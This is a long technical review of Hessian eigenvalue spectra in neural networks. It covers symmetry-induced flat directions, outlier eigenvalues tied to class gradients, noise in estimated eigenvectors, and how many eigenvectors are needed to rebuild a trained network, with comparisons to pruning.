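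Making the hidden layer wider only adds zero eigenvalues. With 40 hidden units, the same network would have 920 parameters but still 60 positive eigenvalues. This resembles the finding of the 2016 experiments that extra hidden units mostly add eigenvalues at or near zero, and it doesn't depend on the number of examples. Narrowing the hidden layer to two units leaves 46 parameters and only 4 zero eigenvalues.

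A symmetry produces a flat direction only if it gives a continuous path of networks that compute the same function, starting from the original point. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, but it moves the network to a separate point in parameter space. The swap alone therefore doesn't determine the curvature at the original point.

For the Hessian itself, as opposed to G, the rule holds where the gradient of the loss is zero. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) states it generally: at a stationary point, every independent continuous symmetry contributes a zero eigenvalue. The paper offers this as a structural explanation for the bulk. Away from stationary points a correction appears. If φ is the direction in which the symmetry moves the parameters, the slope of the loss along φ is zero everywhere, and differentiating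 that statement gives

Hφ = −(∂φ)ᵀ∇L,

where ∂φ is the matrix of derivatives of φ. In the two-parameter network φ is (w₁, −w₂). With a label of 1.5, the gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.5, −0.5), so the formula gives H(1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5), which matches the eigenvalue of 0.5 found earlier.

### Switching on the ReLU

Real networks are nonlinear, and a ReLU removes most of these symmetries. Rescaling a hidden unit by a positive number still leaves the network's output unchanged, because the ReLU's output scales by the same factor and the outgoing weights can cancel it. Rotating two hidden units into each other changes the network's output, because the ReLU of a mixture differs from the mixture of the ReLUs. Of the 400 exactly degenerate directions in the network with 20 inputs, only the 20 rescalings remain.

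Kühn and Rosenow tracked the other 380 eigenvalues as they gradually made the network nonlinear. They used a "leaky" ReLU, which leaves positive signals unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε, so the network is linear at ε = 0 and has ordinary ReLUs at ε = 1. The labels came from a network with the same weights, so the error was zero and the Hessian equalled G. Almost all of the 380 eigenvalues rose in proportion to ε² all the way to ε = 1.

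The square arises because the curvature along a direction v is the average of (∇f·v)² over the inputs. If v is a symmetry direction of the linear network, ∇f·v is zero at ε = 0 and at first grows in proportion to ε, so its square grows as ε². Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 makes these eigenvalues four times larger. The argument also applies to deeper networks and other data, at least for small ε. Kühn and Rosenow call the resulting directions pseudo-Goldstone modes, a term from physics for motions that would require no energy under an exact symmetry but require a little when something weakly breaks the symmetry.

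The ε² law on its own doesn't show that the eigenvalues stay small, since an ordinary ReLU network has ε = 1. For that one needs the sizes. A leaky ReLU is the sum of (1 − ε/2)z and (ε/2)|z|. In this two-layer network, with inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, the cross terms average out and the Hessian becomes

H = (1 − ε/2)² H_lin + (ε/2)² H_abs,

where H_lin belongs to the linear network and H_abs to a network with |z| as its activation. At ε = 1 both have weight ¼, so the nonlinear part is no small correction.

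The two matrices also have the same total curvature, because replacing z by |z| changes only the signs of the entries in each output gradient, not their squares. All of H_lin's curvature is in 60 directions, and H_abs can add at most the same total to the 400 symmetry directions. The average curvature of the symmetry directions is therefore at most 60/400, or 15 per cent, of the average over the other 60. For d inputs and C outputs the limit is C/d, which is 1 per cent for a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs. In this model, then, the symmetry directions of a wide network with few outputs must be much flatter on average than the rest, mainly because the curvature is spread over so many of them.

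### Where the eigenvectors point

If broken symmetry causes the bulk, the bulk eigenvectors should roughly match the old symmetry directions. Kühn and Rosenow test this by measuring how much of each eigenvector lies in the symmetry subspace, which is the space spanned by the linear network's zero directions. Their overlap score is the share of the eigenvector's squared length in that subspace, so it is 1 for a vector entirely inside the subspace and 0 for a vector orthogonal to it.

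The symmetry subspace covers 400 of the network's 460 dimensions, so a random vector already scores 400/460, or 0.87. A score near 1 for a bulk eigenvector is therefore weak evidence. The leading eigenvectors provide stronger evidence, because most of them score close to zero, far below this baseline.

The exceptions are three extra outliers, one per output. ReLU activations are never negative, so the output gradients have a nonzero average over the inputs, and this average adds a large eigenvalue for each output. In a simplified wide network with one output, Kühn and Rosenow calculate that the top eigenvector has half of its squared length inside the symmetry subspace. The steepest direction can therefore have a large component along directions that were flat in the linear network.

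The pattern was also less clear in a similar but deeper network, with three layers of weights. The leading overlaps levelled off around 0.2, and most of the rising eigenvalues stopped following the ε² law before ε reached 1, but the two groups of eigenvectors were still clearly separate.

### A network trained on photographs

Kühn and Rosenow then studied a network trained to classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. It has 3,072 input values, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units each and 410,880 parameters. Each of the 50,000 training images can add at most nine to the rank of G, so the counting bound on the rank is 450,000. This is more than the number of parameters, so the bound doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues.

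For comparison, the researchers copied the trained weights into a network without ReLUs. With nine effective outputs, this linear network has 3,072 × 9 = 27,648 directions that affect the output and 383,232 that do not. Only 32,768 of those 383,232 come from inserting a matrix and its inverse between layers. Another 350,336 change how the first layer responds to the pixels without affecting the output, because the later layers reduce 128 hidden signals to nine effective outputs. The last 128 come from the softmax.

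Kühn and Rosenow predicted far fewer steep directions than 27,648, and this further reduction comes from the data. Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, so 100 directions in the space of images hold 90 per cent of the variance. A weight change that responds only to the remaining directions hardly alters the outputs, because the images vary so little along them. Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the 100 main directions to equal variance, a procedure called whitening, and left the others with much less. In the comparison network, those others have no variance at all, which leaves 100 × 9 = 900 steep directions.

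| Source of flatness | Directions it removes | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 410,880 |
| Architecture of the linear network | 383,232 | 27,648 |
| Low-variance image directions | 26,748 | 900 |

Kühn and Rosenow computed the top 5,000 eigenvectors of the trained ReLU network's Hessian, and the results matched the prediction well. Apart from nine leading outliers, the first 900 eigenvectors had overlaps with the symmetry subspace close to zero, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. Only later eigenvectors had overlaps close to 1. Together, the 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95 per cent of the linear network's 900-dimensional steep subspace, compared with 1.2 per cent for 5,000 random directions.

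The roughly 406,000 eigenvectors that could not be computed share the remaining 5 per cent, equivalent to 45 dimensions, so on average they must lie almost entirely in the symmetry subspace.

Whitening affects how clearly the 900 directions stand out. With the original variances, the coverage fell to 88 per cent, the overlaps changed gradually and the spectrum had no visible step at the 900th eigenvalue. In linear regression the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so inputs whose variances decline smoothly give eigenvalues that decline smoothly. A similar effect probably contributes to the gradual spectra of larger networks. The number 900 also follows from keeping 100 image directions.

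The network classified 52.7 per cent of the test images correctly with whitened inputs and 53.3 per cent without whitening, which is normal for fully connected networks on this dataset but well below what convolutional networks achieve. Training had not reached an exact minimum, so the Hessian did not necessarily have the same zeros as G.

Kühn and Rosenow also tested a very small convolutional network, which slides a kernel of 11 weights along its input and combines the results using 190 more weights. If the input wraps around at the edges, the network has 11 exact continuous symmetries. Without wrapping, all but one of them break, yet the 11 flattest eigenvectors still lay almost entirely in the space of the original symmetries. A random vector's overlap with that space would be only 0.055, so this is the cleaner test of where flat eigenvectors point. But 11 directions out of 201 are too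 few to form a bulk, and the construction doesn't yet cover convolutional networks with many layers and channels, such as VGG11, where Papyan measured a large concentration of eigenvalues at zero.

### Symmetries of the Hessian itself

Arjevani first explains why eigenvalues repeat. Suppose a rotation, reflection or permutation g leaves the Hessian H unchanged, so that gH = Hg. If Hv = λv, then H(gv) = gHv = λ(gv), so gv is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Unless gv is a multiple of v, λ occurs at least twice.

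One of Arjevani's examples is the function that adds up the products of all pairs of coordinates. With four coordinates, its Hessian has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and the eigenvalues are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Permuting the coordinates never changes this matrix, even at the point (1, 2, 3, 4), which every nontrivial permutation moves. A point with no symmetry can therefore have a highly symmetric Hessian. Trained weights generally look irregular, so a search confined to symmetries of the weights would miss this kind of symmetry in the Hessian.

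In a neural network, the symmetry can come from the architecture and the data together. Arjevani analyses, for example, the 2016 task of separating two clusters, here centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the two input coordinates does not change the data distribution, and at the minima in question each first-layer unit gives equal weight to both inputs. A small change to the weights on the first input therefore has, on average, the same effect on the loss as the same change to the weights on the second, so swapping the two sets of weights leaves the Hessian unchanged.

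The smallest version has three layers of weights and two units in each hidden layer. Without the two biases of the final layer, it has 16 parameters, and its Hessian has ten zero eigenvalues and six nonzero ones, which symmetry forces into three pairs. Restoring the two biases breaks the symmetry. The Hessian then has 18 eigenvalues, with twelve zeros, one remaining pair and four single values. The largest of the original pairs has split into the two outliers that the 2016 paper reported. The size of such splits is limited because, when a single parameter is added, each old eigenvalue must lie between two neighbouring new ones.

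Clusters in random positions have no exact symmetry, so Arjevani moves the k cluster centres to the nearest set of mutually perpendicular positions. In this reference problem, which treats all classes alike, symmetry makes one eigenvalue occur k − 1 times. When the centres are moved back, it splits into k − 1 separate outliers. This offers an explanation for why the outlier count grows with the number of classes, as earlier experiments had found. In the reference problem, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero. For 15 classes and a network without biases, that is 29 out of 1,800.

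Hessian eigenvalues can be near zero before any training. Averaged over random initialisations, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of size at most order 1/h that occurs at least (h − 1)² times, where h is the number of units in each hidden layer. Arjevani shows that an individual wide network then very probably has nearly all of its eigenvalues close to zero at initialisation. Training may still change which directions belong to this bulk.

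### How many flat directions come from exact symmetry?

Arjevani argues that the exact symmetries of a ReLU network account for only a vanishing fraction of its flat directions. The clearest proof concerns a network with one output, h inputs and two hidden layers of h units, in which the second layer's weights and biases are all positive. The inputs to that layer's ReLUs are then always positive, so the layer behaves linearly, and its weights W₂ affect the output only through the product W₃W₂. A small change to a column of W₂ that is orthogonal to W₃ therefore leaves the output unchanged, which gives h − 1 flat directions for each of the h columns.

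For h = 100, that makes 9,900 flat directions, while the rescaling symmetries supply only 200. The network has 20,301 parameters, so about half of the directions in parameter space are flat. The Hessian has at least h(h − 1) zero eigenvalues for any data and any loss, at minima and elsewhere, but this guarantee depends on the ReLU. The proof fails if the ReLU is replaced with GELU, a smooth activation common in language models. The number of zero eigenvalues guaranteed under cross-entropy is then only proportional to h.

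This is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow, who attribute nearly the whole bulk to symmetry, because the two papers count different directions. The exact symmetries of the CIFAR-10 network consist of 256 rescalings and 128 softmax shifts, which amount to less than 0.1 per cent of its parameters. Kühn and Rosenow count 383,232 directions in the linear network, which has a far larger symmetry group. Arjevani's extra directions exist because one layer behaves linearly. In both accounts, most of the flat directions are changes to a layer that later layers of a linear network would cancel or discard.

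For regression with a single output, Arjevani reports that the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which counts against theories that tie it to the number of classes. The linear count gives the same result, since d inputs and one output leave d × 1 steep directions.

Kühn and Rosenow identify the flat eigenvectors and check them in a trained network, but nothing in their linear network particularly explains why eigenvalues would form clusters. Arjevani predicts clusters and repeated eigenvalues, but mostly at minima simple enough to write down. The symmetries Arjevani uses also depend on the data distribution, which is known exactly for data drawn from Gaussian clusters but not for photographs or text. Arjevani finds only approximate symmetries in the internal signals of a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

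The two accounts also differ in their starting points. Arjevani's reference problems are usually small modifications, such as removing two biases or moving the cluster centres. Kühn and Rosenow make a large change by removing every ReLU, and their evidence that the eigenvectors persist after this change is mostly numerical. Neither account gives a formula for the power-law tail that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model.

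### What carries over to transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have exact continuous symmetries in their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head compares tokens by multiplying a query with a key, so only the product of the query and key matrices matters. It passes information on through a value matrix and an output matrix, and again only their product matters. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) concludes that one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two matrices in each pair, separately for every head. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) uses a smaller set of symmetries for queries and keys, consisting of rotations and reflections. It adds that swapping whole heads creates no flat directions, for the same reason as swapping hidden units.

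These symmetries are much too few to explain the bulk. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, each with queries, keys and values of length 64. The invertible-matrix symmetries give each head 2 × 64² = 8,192 exactly degenerate directions, or about 1.2 million in all, which is roughly 1 per cent of the model's 124 million parameters. If the head size stays the same, this share shrinks as models get wider. Many newer models also rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, which removes most of the query–key symmetries.

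Arjevani includes one transformer, with a single attention head whose query, key and value are vectors of length h. From a few examples of the form y = a + x, the model has to infer whether a is 1 or −1 and then predict y for a new x. At an exact solution, 3h − 3 of the Hessian's 3h eigenvalues are zero. The solution sets the query and key vectors to zero, and attention depends on their product, so changing either one alone has no effect. This accounts for 2h of the zeros. The other h − 3 arise because the tokens occupy only three dimensions, so changing the value vector in the remaining dimensions has no effect either. A trained language model doesn't normally have queries and keys of zero, and its tokens span many more dimensions, so we can learn little from this result about models of practical size.

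The weakly broken symmetries are more promising because the fully connected blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters in GPT-2's layers. Kühn and Rosenow expect their mechanism to apply to these blocks, but they did not test it on a transformer. A test would have to account for attention, normalisation and the residual connections that carry signals around each block. These connections feed every hidden signal directly into later layers, so transforming the signals between two blocks requires transforming them throughout the model.

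## What information do the top eigenvectors carry?

The outlier eigenvalues of an image classifier's Hessian come from the average gradients of its classes, so moving the weights along the top eigenvectors shifts the network's answers from one class to another. It is less clear how much these eigenvectors reveal about how the network arrives at those answers.

### Class means and the spread around them

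The Gauss–Newton matrix G is an average of products ggᵀ, where each g is a gradient. For any group of vectors with mean m,

average of ggᵀ = mmᵀ + average of (g − m)(g − m)ᵀ.

The first term has rank one. If we sort the gradients into C classes and split each class in the same way, into its mean and the spread around it, the class means together contribute a matrix of rank at most C. The spread within the classes contributes the rest.

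Class mean gradients can produce outlier eigenvalues even when they are short compared with the individual variation around them. Suppose every gradient in a class has a shared part with squared length 1 and an individual part with squared length 9, and the individual parts vary evenly over 1,000 other directions. The shared direction then has eigenvalue 1, and each of the others has eigenvalue 0.009. The outlier is more than a hundred times larger than any eigenvalue in the bulk, but it accounts for only a tenth of the total curvature.

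Papyan applies this split to the gradients an image would produce under every possible label. A picture of a cat has one gradient if we label it a cat and another if we label it a dog. Under cross-entropy, G is exactly the average of ggᵀ over these gradients, each weighted by the probability the network gives the label. After training, the gradients for correct labels average to nearly zero, so the wrong labels matter most. Papyan first averages over all images with the same true class and the same wrong label, such as cats labelled as dogs, and then over the wrong labels for each true class.

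The C class means produce the outliers. The differences between, say, the cats-as-dogs mean and the overall cat mean produce up to C² − 2C smaller eigenvalues, or 80 for ten classes. Differences between individual images produce the bulk. Papyan tested this by removing one part at a time from G for VGG11, trained on 136 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each time, the matching group of eigenvalues disappeared.

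For a VGG11 trained on handwritten digits, removing G from the Hessian eliminated the outliers, and removing the residual R made the bulk much narrower. The outliers therefore reflect how sensitive the outputs are, so they should also appear in the behavioural Hessian, whose bulk should be narrower.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, found similar clustering in the gradients of the individual class scores. The gradients of any one score point in similar directions for all images, and slightly more so for images of that class. Gradients of different scores are nearly perpendicular. If cₖ is the mean gradient of score k and pₖ is the probability of class k, then

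G ≈ Σ Aₖₗ cₖcₗᵀ + noise,

where Aₖₗ is the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) when k = l and of −pₖpₗ otherwise. Each row of A adds up to zero because the probabilities add up to one, so the first term has rank at most C − 1. A simulation with random gradients and ten classes duly gave nine outliers. Fort and Ganguli add that mean gradients of different lengths would give ten, but the first term cannot exceed rank nine whatever the lengths. The tenth outlier in Papyan's networks could arise because real gradients also depend on what the image shows, so the ten class means need not fit into nine dimensions.

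The clustering already exists in untrained networks, so finding as many outliers as classes does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

### The decision boundary

With two classes, the factor p(1 − p) scales each image's contribution to G, where p is the probability the network assigns to either class. This factor is 0.25 when the two classes are equally probable and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. The top eigenvectors should therefore mainly reflect images near the decision boundary.

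In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues tested this connection in networks with around 100,000 parameters, small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly. Most of the tasks involved separating clusters of points in a plane, where one can draw the boundary. For points across the plane, they computed the gradient of the loss, using the network's own prediction as the label, and measured the gradient's cosine similarity to each eigenvector of the Hessian.

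Near the boundary, the similarity to one of the top eigenvectors was usually close to 1 or −1, with opposite signs on the two sides. In a task with three clusters, the first eigenvector matched the boundary between one pair of classes and the second matched the boundary between another pair. Random directions, randomly chosen eigenvectors and the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues showed almost no similarity. The match held throughout training, beginning with the untrained network's arbitrary boundary.

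Some of this agreement follows from the way G is built. The experiment also shows that different eigenvectors can pick out different sections of the boundary. It doesn't establish the paper's further claim that the number of outliers is proportional to the boundary's complexity. Networks that had first learned random labels had more complex boundaries and more outliers, but on a checkerboard task there were two outliers for both a nearly straight boundary and a more winding one.

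Sabanayagam and colleagues also counted the eigenvectors whose average similarity to the training gradients exceeded about 0.01. For the three clusters, 5.5 per cent of all eigenvectors exceeded this threshold after normal training, and 15.6 per cent did after training that started from random labels. The normally trained network had only two outliers, but 5.5 per cent would be 5,500 eigenvectors in a network with 100,000 parameters. Many eigenvectors besides the outliers are therefore at least weakly connected to the training examples.

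### Moving a classifier along its top eigenvectors

A more direct test is to change the weights and measure the effect. Vigna and Bontemps (*Hessian Surgery*, 2026) estimated nine top Hessian eigenvectors for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.6 million parameters, and measured how a small step along each one changed accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class. They then combined steps to raise accuracy on the weakest classes, re-estimating the eigenvectors after each move.

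After eight moves, none longer than 0.02, accuracy rose from 68.6 to 76.1 per cent on cats and from 69.0 to 74.9 per cent on dogs, but fell from 90.5 to 84.0 per cent on horses. Overall accuracy barely changed. This is expected, since moving along the class means favours some classes at the expense of others.

For comparison, Vigna and Bontemps moved the network a distance of 2 in a random direction perpendicular to the nine eigenvectors. Accuracy on every class stayed within 0.2 percentage points, and they took this as evidence that the information separating the classes is concentrated in nine directions. But a random direction in 23.6 million dimensions has almost no component along any nine given directions anyway. Their eight clearly positive eigenvalues add up to about 2,300, so in the quadratic model an unrestricted random step of the same length would gain only

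½ × 2,300 × 2² / 23,600,000 ≈ 0.0002

in loss from the top eigenvectors. By this test, the top eigenvectors would look irrelevant too.

Another of their experiments gave conflicting evidence. They trained the adjusted network further, removing the part of each gradient along the nine top eigenvectors. Accuracy dropped from 76.1 to 71.0 per cent on cats and from 74.9 to 71.5 per cent on dogs, so movement in the bulk may change how a network treats each class when training determines the direction. Vigna and Bontemps attribute the drop to the projection, which they updated only once per pass through the data while the top eigenvectors kept rotating. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

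### Large weights

In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) examined which parameters the top eigenvectors involve. They approximated up to 1,500 Hessian eigenvectors of ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters. Their method multiplies the Hessian by many random vectors in parallel, whereas Lanczos computes its products one after another.

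One study compared the top k Hessian eigenvectors with the k largest weights in four networks. It measured their overlap as the average share of the eigenvectors' squared length that falls on those weights. By chance, this would be k/N, where N is the total number of weights. The overlap was well above chance in all four networks, and for ResNet-18 it was more than 1,000 times the chance level at small k.

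The overlap is still small in absolute terms, as Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. For k = 100 in ResNet-18, chance is 0.00086 per cent, so even an overlap a thousand times that leaves more than 99 per cent of the squared length on other weights. The network was also far from fully trained, with 17 per cent accuracy on the thousand-class ImageNet dataset after slightly less than one pass through the data. A fully trained digit classifier with 7,030 parameters showed the same tendency, though less strongly than early in training.

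Large weights don't have to be the sensitive ones. The two-parameter network computes the same function at (2, ½) as at (1, 1), but its output gradient at (2, ½) is (½, 2), so the top eigenvector has 94 per cent of its squared length on the smaller weight. The overlap that Fernandez and colleagues found must therefore depend on the particular weights that training produces. Rescaling a ReLU network's hidden units could change the overlap without changing what the network computes.

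### When noise hides an eigenvector

Researchers usually estimate the top eigenvectors from a sample of the data, so the estimates depend on the sample. When Vigna and Bontemps used 128 images instead of 512, the space spanned by their top nine eigenvectors tilted by 24 degrees on average. With 256 images, it tilted by 14 degrees.

Random matrix theory suggests that weaker directions suffer more. Suppose the true matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue θ, with eigenvector v, and we observe

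M = θvvᵀ + W,

where W is a large symmetric matrix of random noise. Let σ be the scale of the noise, defined so that the eigenvalues of W alone fill the range from −2σ to 2σ. A result from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices*, gives the squared overlap between v and the top eigenvector of M as the matrix grows:

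squared overlap = 1 − σ²/θ² if θ > σ, and 0 otherwise.

If θ = 2σ, the overlap is 1 − ¼ = 0.75, and the top eigenvalue of M is 2.5σ, clearly outside the noise. If θ = 1.1σ, the overlap is 1 − 1/1.21 = 0.17. The top eigenvalue is then about 2.01σ, barely past the edge of the noise, and its eigenvector is mostly noise. If θ is below σ, the top eigenvector of M has no overlap with v.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, Granziol and Baskerville (2020) apply this to a Hessian measured on a batch of B examples. If s is the noise in each entry for a single example, then σ = s√(N/B), which is large when the number of parameters N is much larger than B. They conclude that "only sharp directions retain information from the true loss surface", where the true loss is the average over all possible data.

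Granziol and Baskerville's theorem assumes that the true Hessian has a fixed number of nonzero eigenvalues and that the rest are exactly zero. It therefore can't be evidence that only a few directions matter, and a power-law spectrum like the one Meterez and colleagues measured does not fit the assumption. The theorem also requires the noise in different entries to be essentially independent, but in a network each example adds a structured, low-rank matrix to G, so errors in different entries are related. Granziol and Baskerville expect the principle to hold more widely but do not prove it.

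Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, reports that real networks show random-matrix statistics at the scale of neighbouring eigenvalues. But matrices with a definite structure can have these statistics too, so finding them doesn't imply that the bulk eigenvectors are meaningless.

Even if the model were accurate, a noisy estimate of a direction would not mean that the direction carries no information. Using four times as many examples halves σ without changing the network. A direction with θ = 1.1σ then has θ = 2.2σ in terms of the new σ, and its overlap rises from 0.17 to 0.79. The overlap of a direction with θ = 0.6σ rises from zero to 0.31. If we only want to know what the network does on a fixed set of inputs, its behavioural Hessian on those inputs has no sampling noise, however small the eigenvalues.

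### When the classes are tokens

The class picture involves many more eigenvalues in a language model, whose classes are tokens. Llama 2 has 32,000 of them, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 128,000. In the 8,192-token model that Meterez and colleagues measured, the head of the spectrum was about the size expected from one outlier per token. But Papyan's intermediate group would have up to 8,192² − 2 × 8,192 ≈ 67 million eigenvalues, or 40 per cent of that model's parameter count.

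Even 100 classes cause difficulties. Vigna and Bontemps did not have enough memory to compute all 99 predicted outliers at once for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, so they worked through 45 of them in stages. This reduced the spread in accuracy across classes by 1.6 per cent, compared with 36 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Papyan's analysis also assumes equally common classes, whereas the most common tokens occur many thousands of times more often than the rarest. In natural language, the i-th most common word appears roughly 1/i as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If tokens follow it too, their class means are perpendicular and equally long, and the model is equally unsure about all of them, then each token's eigenvalue is proportional to its frequency, and the eigenvalues of the class part of G follow the power law λ₁/i. The outliers would have no clear gap among them,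 and those for rare tokens could fall within the bulk.

A large vocabulary may also change what the eigenvectors look like. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how strongly the Hessian links the weights of different classes. In a linear classifier that initially gives each of C classes probability 1/C, the part of the Hessian for one class's weights is proportional to (1/C)(1 − 1/C), and the part linking two classes is proportional to −1/C². The second part is smaller in magnitude by a factor of C − 1, which is 9 for ten classes and 31,999 for Llama 2's vocabulary. Dong and colleagues prove similar results for linear models and networks with one hidden layer, under both squared error and cross-entropy, but only before training.

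If the Hessian entries linking different tokens' output weights were exactly zero, one could choose eigenvectors that each changed a single token's score, rather than raising one token's score while lowering another's. But many small entries can add up. For example, adding the same vector to every token's output weights doesn't change the softmax output, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction. Without the linking entries, the curvature would be positive.

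Dong and colleagues treat the structure of the matrix and its spectrum as separate questions, and their theory does not identify the top eigenvectors of a trained language model. Meterez and colleagues counted eigenvalues, and Granziol and Juarev estimated only the eigenvalue density, so neither spectral measurement shows whether each steep direction corresponds to a token.

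## How many eigenvectors are needed to reproduce a trained network?

In experiments on small networks, rebuilding a trained classifier of handwritten digits took thousands of eigenvectors, far more than the ten or so outliers. The steepest directions achieved very little on their own, which suggests that the top eigenvectors alone don't contain what the network has learned.

### Rebuilding a network step by step

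Matveev and colleagues start from a reference point θ_ref, such as the network's parameters before training. The difference between the trained parameters θ* and the reference point has a component c₁ along the first eigenvector v₁ of the behavioural Hessian, c₂ along the second, and so on. Keeping only the first k components gives a partly rebuilt network:

θ̂ₖ = θ_ref + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ.

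The rebuilt network is the reference point at k = 0 and the trained network at k = N. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k at which the rebuilt network performs well enough. The absolute version requires a loss of at most τ (or, for classifiers, an accuracy of at least τ). The relative version requires at least a share q of the improvement from the reference point to the trained network. For example, if the loss is 2 at the reference point and 0.02 after training, q = 0.95 requires a loss of at most 2 − 0.95 × 1.98 ≈ 0.12.

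The meaning of the rank k depends on the reference point. If the reference point is zero, the procedure removes every component of the weights outside the k chosen directions. If it is the random initialisation, the network keeps its initial values in all the other directions, so k counts only the directions in which training had to change the weights. Matveev and colleagues used zero for a regression task and the initialisation for handwritten digits.

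### A task of known size

The regression task used "student" networks trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" with 10 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs. The students had between 2 and 20 hidden neurons and were trained on 2,048 examples of the teacher's behaviour. Each extra hidden neuron adds 21 parameters: ten incoming weights, ten outgoing weights and a bias.

While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron raised the recovery rank by 10.8, about half the neuron's 21 parameters. Beyond the teacher's width, each one raised it by only 1.7. Ten neurons are enough for the task, and most of the directions that further neurons add can be deleted at these tolerances.

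Matveev and colleagues had set the bend at ten neurons in advance. When they estimated its position from the data, they got 9.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8.6 to 11.3. In four variants, with different numbers of inputs and outputs or with noisy training data, the estimates were between 9.4 and 10.9.

The rank also settles early in training. In students at least as wide as the teacher, the rank at a tolerance of 0.075 rose by an average of at most 25 directions between steps 1,025 and 4,000, while test error fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

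### Handwritten digits

Matveev and colleagues trained five networks on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of equal width. The narrowest had 32 neurons per layer and 26,506 parameters, and the widest had 160 per layer and 152,970 parameters. All five classified more than 95 per cent of the test images correctly.

This time there was no bend, and wider networks needed more eigenvectors to reach the same accuracy, roughly in proportion to their parameter count. Matveev and colleagues take this as consistent with the networks still being too small for the task, in the sense that extra width keeps adding directions that matter. But the final accuracies hardly differed, so the extra directions brought little visible benefit. The choice of reference point could explain part of the growth, because the rank flattened less beyond the teacher's width when they repeated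 the teacher–student experiment with the initialisation as the reference point.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Haink, 2023), used zero as the reference point for a digit classifier with about 42,000 parameters and 98.2 per cent test accuracy. Haink added up the network's components along the eigenvectors of the ordinary loss Hessian, in decreasing order of absolute eigenvalue. Accuracy began to improve only at about the 2,000th eigenvector. By about the 2,500th, or 6 per cent of the total, the network performed as well as the original.

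The first 2,000 eigenvectors include every outlier, but on their own they did not improve accuracy. The loss rose while accuracy was recovering, so a recovery rank based on loss would differ from one based on accuracy.

### Curvature times distance

The outliers contributed so little because the trained weights had only small components along them. Leaving out a direction with eigenvalue λ and component c moves the parameters a distance c away from their trained values, which in the quadratic model costs

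½λc².

Leaving out a steep direction therefore raises the loss only slightly if the network is close to the reference point along it. For example, leaving out a direction with eigenvalue 100 and a displacement of 0.01 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005. Leaving out a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 and a displacement of 10 raises it by ½ × 0.001 × 10² = 0.05, which is ten times as much, even though this direction is 100,000 times flatter.

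Haink found that the digit classifier's loss rises sharply on both sides of the minimum along the steepest eigenvector, but the minimum is so close to zero that setting the weights' component along it to zero makes almost no difference. In one layer of a network trained on photographs, Haink kept only the eigenvectors with the largest weight components and lost no accuracy.

In the quadratic model, each omitted eigenvector adds to the loss independently of the others, so the best k to keep are those with the largest λc². When Matveev and colleagues ordered the eigenvectors by λc² in the teacher–student experiment, the recovery rank fell by about half.

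They still order the directions by eigenvalue in their main definition, for two reasons. The eigenvalues depend only on the trained network and the chosen inputs, whereas c also depends on the reference point and on where training ended. The better order also requires computing more of the spectrum. A direction with a tiny eigenvalue and a large displacement may belong near the top of the list, but methods such as Lanczos, which find the steepest directions first, may never reach it.

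### Comparison with pruning

Engineers have long used the same formula to prune networks by removing individual weights. The 1990 method Optimal Brain Damage estimates the increase in loss from deleting a weight as half the weight's squared value times the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019, *EigenDamage*). This is ½λc² with single weights in place of eigenvectors and zero as the reference point.

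Matveev and colleagues compared the recovery rank with three kinds of pruning, all without retraining. The first deletes the smallest weights, the second deletes whole neurons, starting with the least important, and the third is Optimal Brain Damage based on the behavioural Hessian. For each method, they counted the parameters left when performance reached the tolerance limit.

In the teacher–student experiment, this count kept growing after the student became wider than the teacher, while the recovery rank had nearly levelled off. At every width, all three methods kept more parameters than the number of eigenvectors needed in the better order. On MNIST, they also kept more than the ordinary recovery rank. That comparison is imperfect because pruning sets weights to zero, while the projection leaves the other directions at their initial values.

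Pruning one weight at a time misses redundancy shared between weights. Suppose two student neurons respond identically to inputs and each supplies half of the required output. Both look important because deleting either one removes half of that output, but one neuron is enough if its outgoing weights are doubled. Wang and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, in which two closely coupled weights each look as if they could be deleted with almost no increase in loss, because the other can compensate. Deleting both is predicted to increase the loss by 0.02, but the actual increase is 1.99.

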